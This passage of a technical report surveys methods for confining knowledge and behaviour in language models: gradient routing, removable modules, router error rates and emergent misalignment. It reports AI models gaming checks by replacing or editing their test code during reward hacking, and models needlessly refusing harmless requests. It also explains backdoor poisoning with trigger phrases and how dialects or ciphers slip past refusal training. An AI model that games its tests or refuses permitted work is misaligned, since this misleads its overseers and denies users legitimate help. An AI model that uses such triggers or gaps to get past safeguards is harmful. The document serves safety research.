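Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and then measured the gradients that new stories produced without masks. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget block than elsewhere, and much larger ones there than English stories did. In the remaining parameters, Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size.

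The evidence for absorption is incomplete. The researchers suggest that gradient direction matters as well as size. The relative measure can also miss the effect, since in the toy model above it is 0.052 for both pairs of parameters. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found no strong separation in gradient sizes in their own exploratory experiments.

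### Measuring leakage

A more practical question is how much the unlabelled examples teach the parameters that remain. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This showed how much Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss on Spanish. Leakage is then

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

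In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every Spanish story that the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow. The forget block also had the same number of heads and units in every model, so its share of the network shrank as the models grew.

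The measure may also understate leakage. Deleting a block can give some words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model still holds much of the knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but they did not do so when measuring leakage.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The next test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article only one label, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

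They converted each final loss into a *compute penalty*. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model trained on all the data would reach the same loss with 38% less computation. A negative penalty means the method did better than the ordinary model.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
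| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology by this measure, kept far more of the related subjects and improved general knowledge, because the saved computation was used to train on other text. The researchers argue that filtering would look worse for the largest models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, but loss on a small model can't show whether that is true.

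In comparisons made during training at the same loss on the text to be kept, SGTM always had the higher loss on biology. The same was true when the topic to be removed was military history. SGTM also reduces general performance somewhat, and the paper gives this reduction as 5% of compute in one place and 6% in another.

A high loss could also mean that the knowledge is still there but suppressed. To check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did. The models included one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic.

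| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this test, most of the biology was missing after SGTM. Part of the delay could have come from SGTM's slightly worse general performance, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then took about as long as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

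In principle, a developer could keep the version with the block for trusted users, such as medical researchers. But with the standard settings, even that version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masks and a larger block cut the penalty to 30% with the block in place, and it was still 88% once the block was deleted.

### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, designed a method for this purpose called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each restricted domain. On text from a restricted domain, the core of the model and that domain's module both run, and the module always learns while the core learns only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a random module sometimes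 runs and learns too, so that the core works with or without the modules.

The more often the core learns from restricted text, the less separate the domains are. Roland and colleagues measure this with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, letting the core learn from every restricted batch instead of none raised the ratio on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, so the model learned them better. But it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so they were harder to remove.

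The next table compares GRAM with other methods on the same stories. For the LoRA method, the researchers trained a model without the restricted topics, then added each topic through a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a trained model's predictions on the removed topics as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the ratio after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

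| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even with filtering, the ratio is 0.78, because a model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column. Fine-tuning undoes almost all of MaxEnt's effect.

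Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model. A single GRAM run gives 16 versions, because a developer can turn each of its four modules on or off. GRAM's modules also worked well together, but the LoRA model got worse when several adapters were active at once.

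The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run per method at the two largest sizes. GRAM and LoRA followed filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still predict the removed text better than smaller ones do, and fall behind only relative to an ordinary model of the same size.

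GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed half the labels in tests on a model with 400 million parameters. For GRAM, they let unlabelled text run through and update the core and every module, while for filtering and LoRA they treated it as general text. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods, while its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the usual width of the layer's MLP to get good results. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested this directly.

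*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that assigns each source of training data its own subset of removable neurons, so a developer can remove what the model learned from one source.

### What happens in larger, finished models?

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and measured mainly how well they predicted text. In the story experiments and GRAM's half-labelled test, labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. Roland and colleagues add that some dangerous knowledge may be so closely tied to general knowledge that even perfect filtering could not separate them. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

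GRAM's developers also do not know whether the separation survives *instruction tuning*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks to place personal information in chosen parameters of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then instruction-tunes the models, but its purpose is to test unlearning methods.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from larger models that had already learned the hazardous material. Its method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers added eight experts to every layer and trained them on hazardous text, while ordinary text updated only the original experts. Extra loss terms steered hazardous tokens towards the new experts.

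The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The model is Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| REX, new experts deleted | 62.9% |
| REX, new experts deleted, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% |
| The cleaned-up model after instruction tuning | 63.0% |
| The cleaned-up model, instruction-tuned with the new experts put back and then deleted again | 42.8% |
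| RMU alone | 44.1% |
| RMU alone, then instruction tuning | 78.3% |

Deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, so most of the knowledge was still in the original network. Putting the experts back into the cleaned-up model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which shows that they also held the knowledge. It seems much harder to separate knowledge after a model has learned it than to keep it separate from the start.

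Jin and colleagues stress the 42.8%, which is far better than RMU's 78.3%. But the developer gets that result only by keeping the hazardous experts attached during instruction tuning, and someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. The closest test of that situation is instruction tuning without the experts, which raised accuracy to 63.0% even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the tuning data.

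### From knowledge to behaviour

Removing a bad behaviour from a model, unlike removing its knowledge of virology, requires the model to do something better instead. Cloud and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on a five-by-five grid, where a small network learned to move to either a diamond square or a ghost square. They wanted it to choose the diamond, but on most episodes the reward could not depend on which square it had reached, and the network's input showed which squares were under supervision.

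Ordinary training penalised the network for reaching the ghost square under supervision and otherwise rewarded it for reaching either the ghost or the diamond. The network learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to go to a nearby ghost when not. With gradient routing, supervised visits to the ghost updated one module, supervised visits to the diamond updated another, and unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. Using only the diamond module then steered the network towards diamonds, even without supervision. With 5% of the squares supervised, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods with six times as much supervision.

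The task is very simple, and the diamond module could navigate the grid without the other module. Ward and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models that learn reward hacking. They added two sets of neurons, a retain set and a forget set, to a frozen model. Responses that a monitor flagged as hacks updated only the forget set, and all other responses updated both. The reward did not change, so the model gained nothing by hiding a hack from the monitor. They also trained the retain set alone on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

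In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target value. It also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the test, removing a rule from it or changing the problem. The monitor flagged every response that replaced the test, and no others. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged responses, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its responses. With routing, it replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training, but hardly cheated after they deleted the forget set. On a version of the task that allowed no cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

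This result is important because the monitor's errors were systematic, whereas labels in the earlier tests were missing at random. But absorption may explain little of it. The model had already found one hack that earned full reward, so training did little to push it towards the others, and the undetected hacks never became common enough for the retain set to learn them. In some smaller experiments, undetected hacks did appear throughout training and deletion still reduced them, but the researchers also penalised flagged hacks in the version of the model they planned to keep.

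They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 test tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods had low rates of cheating and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

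None of these experiments shows that a developer can confine refusal or honesty to a module. The developer wants to keep refusal, so putting it in a removable block would mostly help someone trying to remove it. A developer could instead route examples of harmful compliance to the block and then delete the block, but the rest of the model would still have to learn to refuse from other examples.

Dishonesty is closer to reward hacking. A developer could route false answers to a forget block wherever someone can check them. But deleting the block would make the model more honest on questions nobody can check only if the same features produce false answers there too. Ward and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a way their method can fail, since deleting what the forget set learned from detected hacks does not help if undetected hacks work differently.

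## How much damage do routing errors do?

If 2% of a dataset of one million examples is relevant to a safety constraint, there are 20,000 relevant examples and 980,000 irrelevant ones. A router that catches 95% of the relevant examples (its *recall*) puts 19,000 of them in scope and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the irrelevant examples, that adds 29,400, so only 39% of the 48,400 flagged examples are relevant (its *precision*).

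Precision is low here mainly because relevant examples are rare. If half the examples were relevant, the same router would have a precision of 97%. A developer can therefore infer little from a router's precision on one dataset about its precision on another with a different share of relevant examples.

### Moving the threshold

Most routers compute a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an example is in scope. The table shows what happens to the million examples as the threshold changes. It assumes the scores of relevant and irrelevant examples form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 95% and 3% above.

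| Recall | Missed examples | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 20 | 325,000 | 6% |
| 99% | 200 | 112,900 | 15% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 29,400 | 39% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 12,200 | 60% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 82% |

As recall rises, catching each additional relevant example adds more false alarms. Raising recall from 80% to 90% adds about four false alarms for every extra relevant example caught, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds about 104. At 95% recall, catching one more relevant example adds about 32 false alarms, so that setting is right only if a missed example does about 32 times as much damage as a false alarm. The actual ratio of damage depends on what the router controls.

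### What missed examples can teach

If a missed prompt is only absent from the refusal examples, the model may still learn to refuse it from similar ones. But if the data also contain a harmful answer to that prompt, ordinary training teaches the model to give that answer. In *Shape it Up!*, a guardrail missed 3% of the harmful examples, and training on them lowered the rate of safe responses by 11 points.

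A larger dataset may not dilute the effect of a fixed number of misses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such dilution for deliberate attacks. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to every dataset. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when its dataset contained 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

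Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to a scoped constraint. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful questions paired with refusals, an equal number of poisoned examples (harmful questions that contained a trigger phrase and had harmful answers), and a varying amount of harmless data. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful questions that lacked the trigger or had a similar phrase in its place. In effect, the constraint covered every harmful question except those with the trigger, and the model learned to apply it with that exception.

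The 250 poisoned documents do not set a danger threshold for ordinary routing errors, such as the 1,000 misses in the opening example, because accidental misses usually have less in common. The poisoned documents all shared one trigger and one kind of response, and no clean text contradicted them. Accidental misses may differ in topic and wording, and for each one the router caught 19 other relevant examples, many of them probably similar.

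The result shows that a low miss rate isn't reassuring by itself. If ten million examples are relevant, a router with 99.9% recall still misses 10,000, and some of those may share a feature that works like a trigger. It is unclear how long such an effect would last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their attacks survive realistic safety training. A related attack, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

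### What false alarms cost

The filter that Shilov and colleagues cite as having 98% recall and 44% precision is a keyword list, although they call it a classifier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* to keep hazardous biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A language model extracted the list's 6,178 terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which helps explain why the filter flags harmless text.

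The 44% comes from a test set in which 36% of the documents were hazardous and many of the harmless ones were difficult cases, such as general biology papers. In the pretraining data, the list flagged 8.42% of all documents. A trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5, which were 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier found roughly the right number of hazardous documents, the list's precision on web text was about 11%. The true figure could be higher, because a threshold of 0.5 may miss hazardous documents. The researchers used a threshold of 0.0105 for their standard two-stage filter.

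These false alarms did surprisingly little harm. The first column of figures below shows the average score on two tests of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The second shows the average score on four general tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

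A developer removing knowledge can therefore set a low threshold. With each false alarm, the model loses one document out of hundreds of millions, and it can learn most of what that document contains from others.

In refusal training, a false alarm is worse because it teaches the model to refuse a harmless request, and Lu and colleagues found that the refusals can spread to similar requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models prompts from ten public test sets and found that the models answer nearly all of the harmless prompts in the classic tests of needless refusal.

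The results are different for specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, arranged in groups of three. Each group sets the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. The models' refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

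To separate caution from accuracy, *Youden's J* subtracts the share of ordinary prompts a model refuses from the share of highest-risk prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement on the highest-risk prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. However, even the highest-risk prompts describe legitimate research, so a model that answers some of them isn't necessarily making a mistake. Youden's J also ignores how common each kind of request is, so the router in the opening example would score 0.92 even though most of its flags are wrong.

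Some refusals come from a separate classifier that checks requests while people use the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes flagged requests to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The average rate can therefore be low even when the model is almost unusable in a particular subject. Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests.

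Developers also choose different points on the trade-off. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in coding-related cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refuses more harmless ones too. A better model can improve on both counts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. None of these results separates refusals caused by false alarms in the training data from other refusals.

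### Recognising the task before doing it

In continual learning, a network may first learn to tell dogs, cats and tigers apart, then learn to tell computers from cars. If nobody says which task a new photo belongs to, the network has to identify the task as well as the class. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, show that the probability of the right class is a product:

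$$P(\text{class}\mid x)=P(\text{task}\mid x)\times P(\text{class}\mid \text{task},x)$$

Suppose the network gives a tiger photo an 80% probability of belonging to the animal task and, given that task, a 90% probability of being a tiger. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Even perfect classification within the animal task would raise it only to 80%. The corresponding losses are 0.22 for the task and 0.11 for the class, which add up to 0.33.

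The product holds for each photo but not necessarily for averages. Suppose the network assigns 100% probability to the right task and the right class on half the photos, and on the other half assigns 60% to the right task and 80% to the right class within that task. The averages are 80% and 90%, which multiply to 72%, but the average probability of the right class overall is 74%, because both kinds of error fall on the same photos. The average task loss and average class loss still add exactly to the average total loss.

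Kim and colleagues also prove that identifying the task is closely tied to *out-of-distribution detection*, recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from. Each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it, and dividing each estimate by their sum gives the task probabilities. If the right task's detector outputs 95% and every other detector outputs 5%, the right task gets 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95% when there are two tasks. With twenty tasks it gets only 0.95 / (0.95 + 19 × 0.05) = 50%, so a router with many categories needs much more accurate detectors. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that ordinary detectors leave useful information unused, because the system knows the other tasks and may have stored examples from them. Their method uses both to compare how likely an input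 is if it belongs to a given task with how likely it is if it belongs to another.

The product rule assumes that tasks don't overlap, so a network that picks the wrong task cannot get the class right. For a safety constraint, the rule needs another term. If the router sends a share $\rho$ of relevant prompts to the right treatment, where the model complies with the constraint at rate $a$, and the compliance rate on the rest is $b$, then

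$$\text{overall compliance}=\rho a+(1-\rho)b$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $a=0.99$, overall compliance is 94.1% if $b=0$ (the product rule) and 98.6% if $b=0.9$. The product rule is a good approximation when a router chooses between separate models or adapters during use and the wrong one almost always fails. When the router acts only during training, $b$ is the model's compliance rate on examples the router missed, which can be high if the safety training generalises.

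The rule also fails when a request belongs to two categories, such as privacy and fraud, or to none. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of the tasks learned so far.

### Routers that work during use

SERAC, an early system for correcting facts in a language model, illustrates the damage from routing errors when the wrong route nearly always fails. It leaves the original model unchanged and stores each correction in a memory, for example that the UK prime minister is Boris Johnson (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*). A *scope classifier* estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second model answers using that correction. Otherwise the original model answers. Corrections can't spill over through the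 original model's parameters, because those never change, so the remaining errors come from the classifier or the second model.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on two tasks. A hard in-scope question, such as "Where is Boris Johnson prime minister?", takes some reasoning. A hard out-of-scope question looks related but has an answer that should not change. In the fact-checking data, the in-scope questions are not divided by difficulty.

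| Questions | Question answering | Fact checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

In the question-answering task, the classifier correctly routed 85.5% of hard in-scope questions to the second model. The second model was right on 98.7% of such questions, so the classifier caused most of the failures. If the two kinds of error are independent, the system succeeds on 0.855 × 0.987 = 84% of these questions. The second model was right on 12.3% of easy out-of-scope questions and 4.2% of hard ones, so wrongly routing a question to it usually produced a wrong answer.

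Mitchell and colleagues got better results from a classifier that reads the question and the correction together than from one that summarises each separately and compares the summaries. Reading them together raised the share of successful corrections from 92.1% to 98.3% with the smaller of two classifier sizes. A larger classifier helped much less. Separate summaries can lose small but decisive differences, such as whether a claim mentions 105,000 deaths or 111,000.

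Later systems use routers to choose between adapters trained for different tasks. In *Macaron-V1* (2026), the model itself picks one of four labels for each request, and it chose correctly on 6,391 of 6,448 examples (99.1%). Most errors were between the two most similar categories, general chat and personal assistance. These examples came from the adapters' training data, so the figure does not measure how well the router handles new kinds of request.

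Unfamiliar requests can reduce performance much more than occasional wrong choices do. In one test in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), a model turned structured data into sentences, which were scored by how many words they shared with a reference text. The score was 72.4 with the right adapter, 68.1 when a router chose the adapter, and 51.1 when the right adapter was missing from the collection.

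### Random and systematic errors

Recall measures how many harmful prompts the router misses, but not which kinds. Suppose the training data pair each of the 19,000 caught prompts with a refusal and each of the 1,000 missed ones with a harmful answer. If the misses are random, nothing in a prompt predicts whether the router caught it. When the model refuses with probability $p$, 95% of the examples push $p$ up with a strength of $1-p$, and 5% push it down with a strength of $p$. The two effects balance at $p=0.95$, so the model learns to refuse about 95% of the time on every kind of harmful prompt. If it always gives its most likely response, it refuses every time.

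Now suppose the 1,000 missed prompts are exactly the harmful prompts written in one dialect. The model can recognise the dialect, and every example in it trains the model to answer, so the loss is lowest when the model always refuses other harmful prompts and never refuses those in the dialect. The router's recall is still 95%, but every harmful prompt in the dialect gets a harmful answer. A language the router cannot process, or a disguise such as a cipher, would have the same effect. The triggers used by Souly and colleagues are systematic misses that an attacker created on purpose.

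If the missed dialect prompts are merely absent from the refusal data, the gap is less certain, because refusal may generalise to them.

When a developer filters data to remove knowledge, even the examples the filter misses at random can add up, because nothing in the remaining data counteracts them. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning Spanish this way, but its loss on Spanish fell quickly once a few randomly chosen Spanish stories got through, because they all taught the same language. A forget block would have absorbed much of that learning.

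Systematic errors often come from the router's training data. The expert-labelled documents that O'Brien and colleagues used were almost all scientific papers, but hazardous information can also appear in lectures, news articles or exam questions. To make their classifier less dependent on the style of papers, they had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms. They also added labels for about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged.

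The list's 98% recall could not reveal this kind of blind spot. The hazardous documents in the test set were papers, rewritten papers, or web documents that the list had already flagged and so could not miss. The test included no hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms, so the list's miss rate on ordinary web text is unknown.

Measuring that rate takes a lot of labelling. In the opening example, the router leaves 951,600 examples out of scope, and 1,000 of them, or about one in 950, are misses. A developer who labels a random sample of 1,000 of these examples has a 35% chance of finding no misses, and finding ten would take about 9,500 labels. Testing suspected gaps directly takes less work. If a developer translates 100 known harmful prompts into another language and the router misses them all, those prompts are enough to expose the gap, but the developer has to think of testing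 that language first.

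## Can the effect of training be kept inside its domain?

Even if a router made no mistakes and every harmful example in the fine-tuning data came from one subject, the harm could still spread to other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a hidden security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming.

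*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control used by Betley and colleagues. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment therefore depended on what the answers implied about the intentions of whoever wrote them, and the code alone was not enough to cause it.

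A second language model measures the effect by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. By this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48.

Kaczér and colleagues note that the effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o, though later work produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. Data that doesn't look dangerous has also caused the effect, including harmless examples of reward hacking and examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences.

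### How robust is the effect?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Small properties of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

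Even the security-course control does not always work. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-course version.

The expected difference did appear in the gradients. Nadaf used the inner-product calculation from the report's first section to estimate, for 75 groups of test prompts, how far the first training step would shift probability from an aligned answer to a misaligned one. Insecure code had a larger effect than its educational counterpart in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and ordinary chat text had a larger effect than either. The first step also predicted how much each group would shift over 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The gradients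 are therefore much more useful for predicting which answers will move than for judging whether the training data are harmful.

### A narrow solution exists

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code or give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that such training usually makes the model misaligned more broadly because general misalignment is easier to learn. As Kaczér and colleagues describe this explanation, the general solution needs smaller parameter changes and is more stable.

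The experiments behind this explanation used about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the harm to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the data further prevented this, but also stopped the model from learning the bad medical advice.

A KL penalty on other subjects worked much better. GPT-4o rewrote each medical question, with a correct and an incorrect answer, as a similar question in another field such as finance. The loss was then

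$$L=\ell_{\text{task}}(\text{bad medical advice})+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{other subjects})$$

where the penalty compares the trained model with the original chat model. In the report's terms, the scope of the constraint is everything except the domain of the task.

| Training data and loss | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
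| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent the model from learning the general solution. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but scaling up their parameter changes made misaligned answers appear. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show up in the test.

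The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, and two adapters of different sizes. For *efficiency*, they scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller parameter change, even when the narrow one had its best scale. For *stability*, they replaced a solution $x$ with

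$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much of it to add. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more.

In the last test, the researchers trained a narrowly misaligned model, then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model drifted back to general misalignment with both the vector and the adapters. If a company fine-tunes a model narrowly and a customer continues the training without the penalty, the effect could therefore spread beyond its domain. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made the misalignment narrow, so the drift can be reversed.

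### Why would the general solution fit better?

It is odd that being harmful about everything should help a model predict bad medical advice. One hypothesis is that a narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and its loss is very high whenever it fails to. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives each bad answer in the training data a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow model gives it 95% when it recognizes the question as medical, which is 98% of the time, and 0.1% otherwise. The narrow model has a higher average probability, 93.1%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.188, because its rare failures add so much loss.

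One objection to the hypothesis is that chat models recognise medical questions easily. They could also lean towards bad advice when unsure whether a question is medical, without becoming harmful about everything else. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* tests the hypothesis by adding obvious hints that the training examples belong to a particular domain. The hints reduced emergent misalignment while the models stayed misaligned within the domain, as the hypothesis predicts. But an obvious hint also gives the model something simple to attach the behaviour to, which might work even if the model could already recognise medical questions reliably.

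Other evidence supports the link between low loss and broad harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. They tried 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training, but none gave a model that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. All of these runs used one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. Unlike the KL penalty, changing the schedule doesn't add any information about how the model should behave elsewhere.

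The general solution may also be easy to find because the model already contains most of it. Nadaf had an unmodified model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its activations lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

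But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this did not confine the harm to its domain. Removing the same directions from the gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%. Training may weaken helpful features as well as strengthen harmful ones. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating a single feature that had weakened during training on bad advice could realign a model.

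### Seven ways to use a small alignment dataset

The KL penalty above used a parallel example in another subject for each medical question. Developers will usually have far fewer such examples, so a 2025 comparison of seven methods allowed only a small *proxy dataset* to represent all the situations in which the model should stay aligned. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method a proxy dataset of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

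Let $T$ be the task data and $A$ the proxy data. The simplest method mixes them, with a weight $\lambda$ on the proxy data:

$$L=\ell(T)+\lambda\,\ell(A)$$

The KL method uses the prompts and answers in $A$ only as places to compare the trained model $p_\theta$ with the original, $p_0$:

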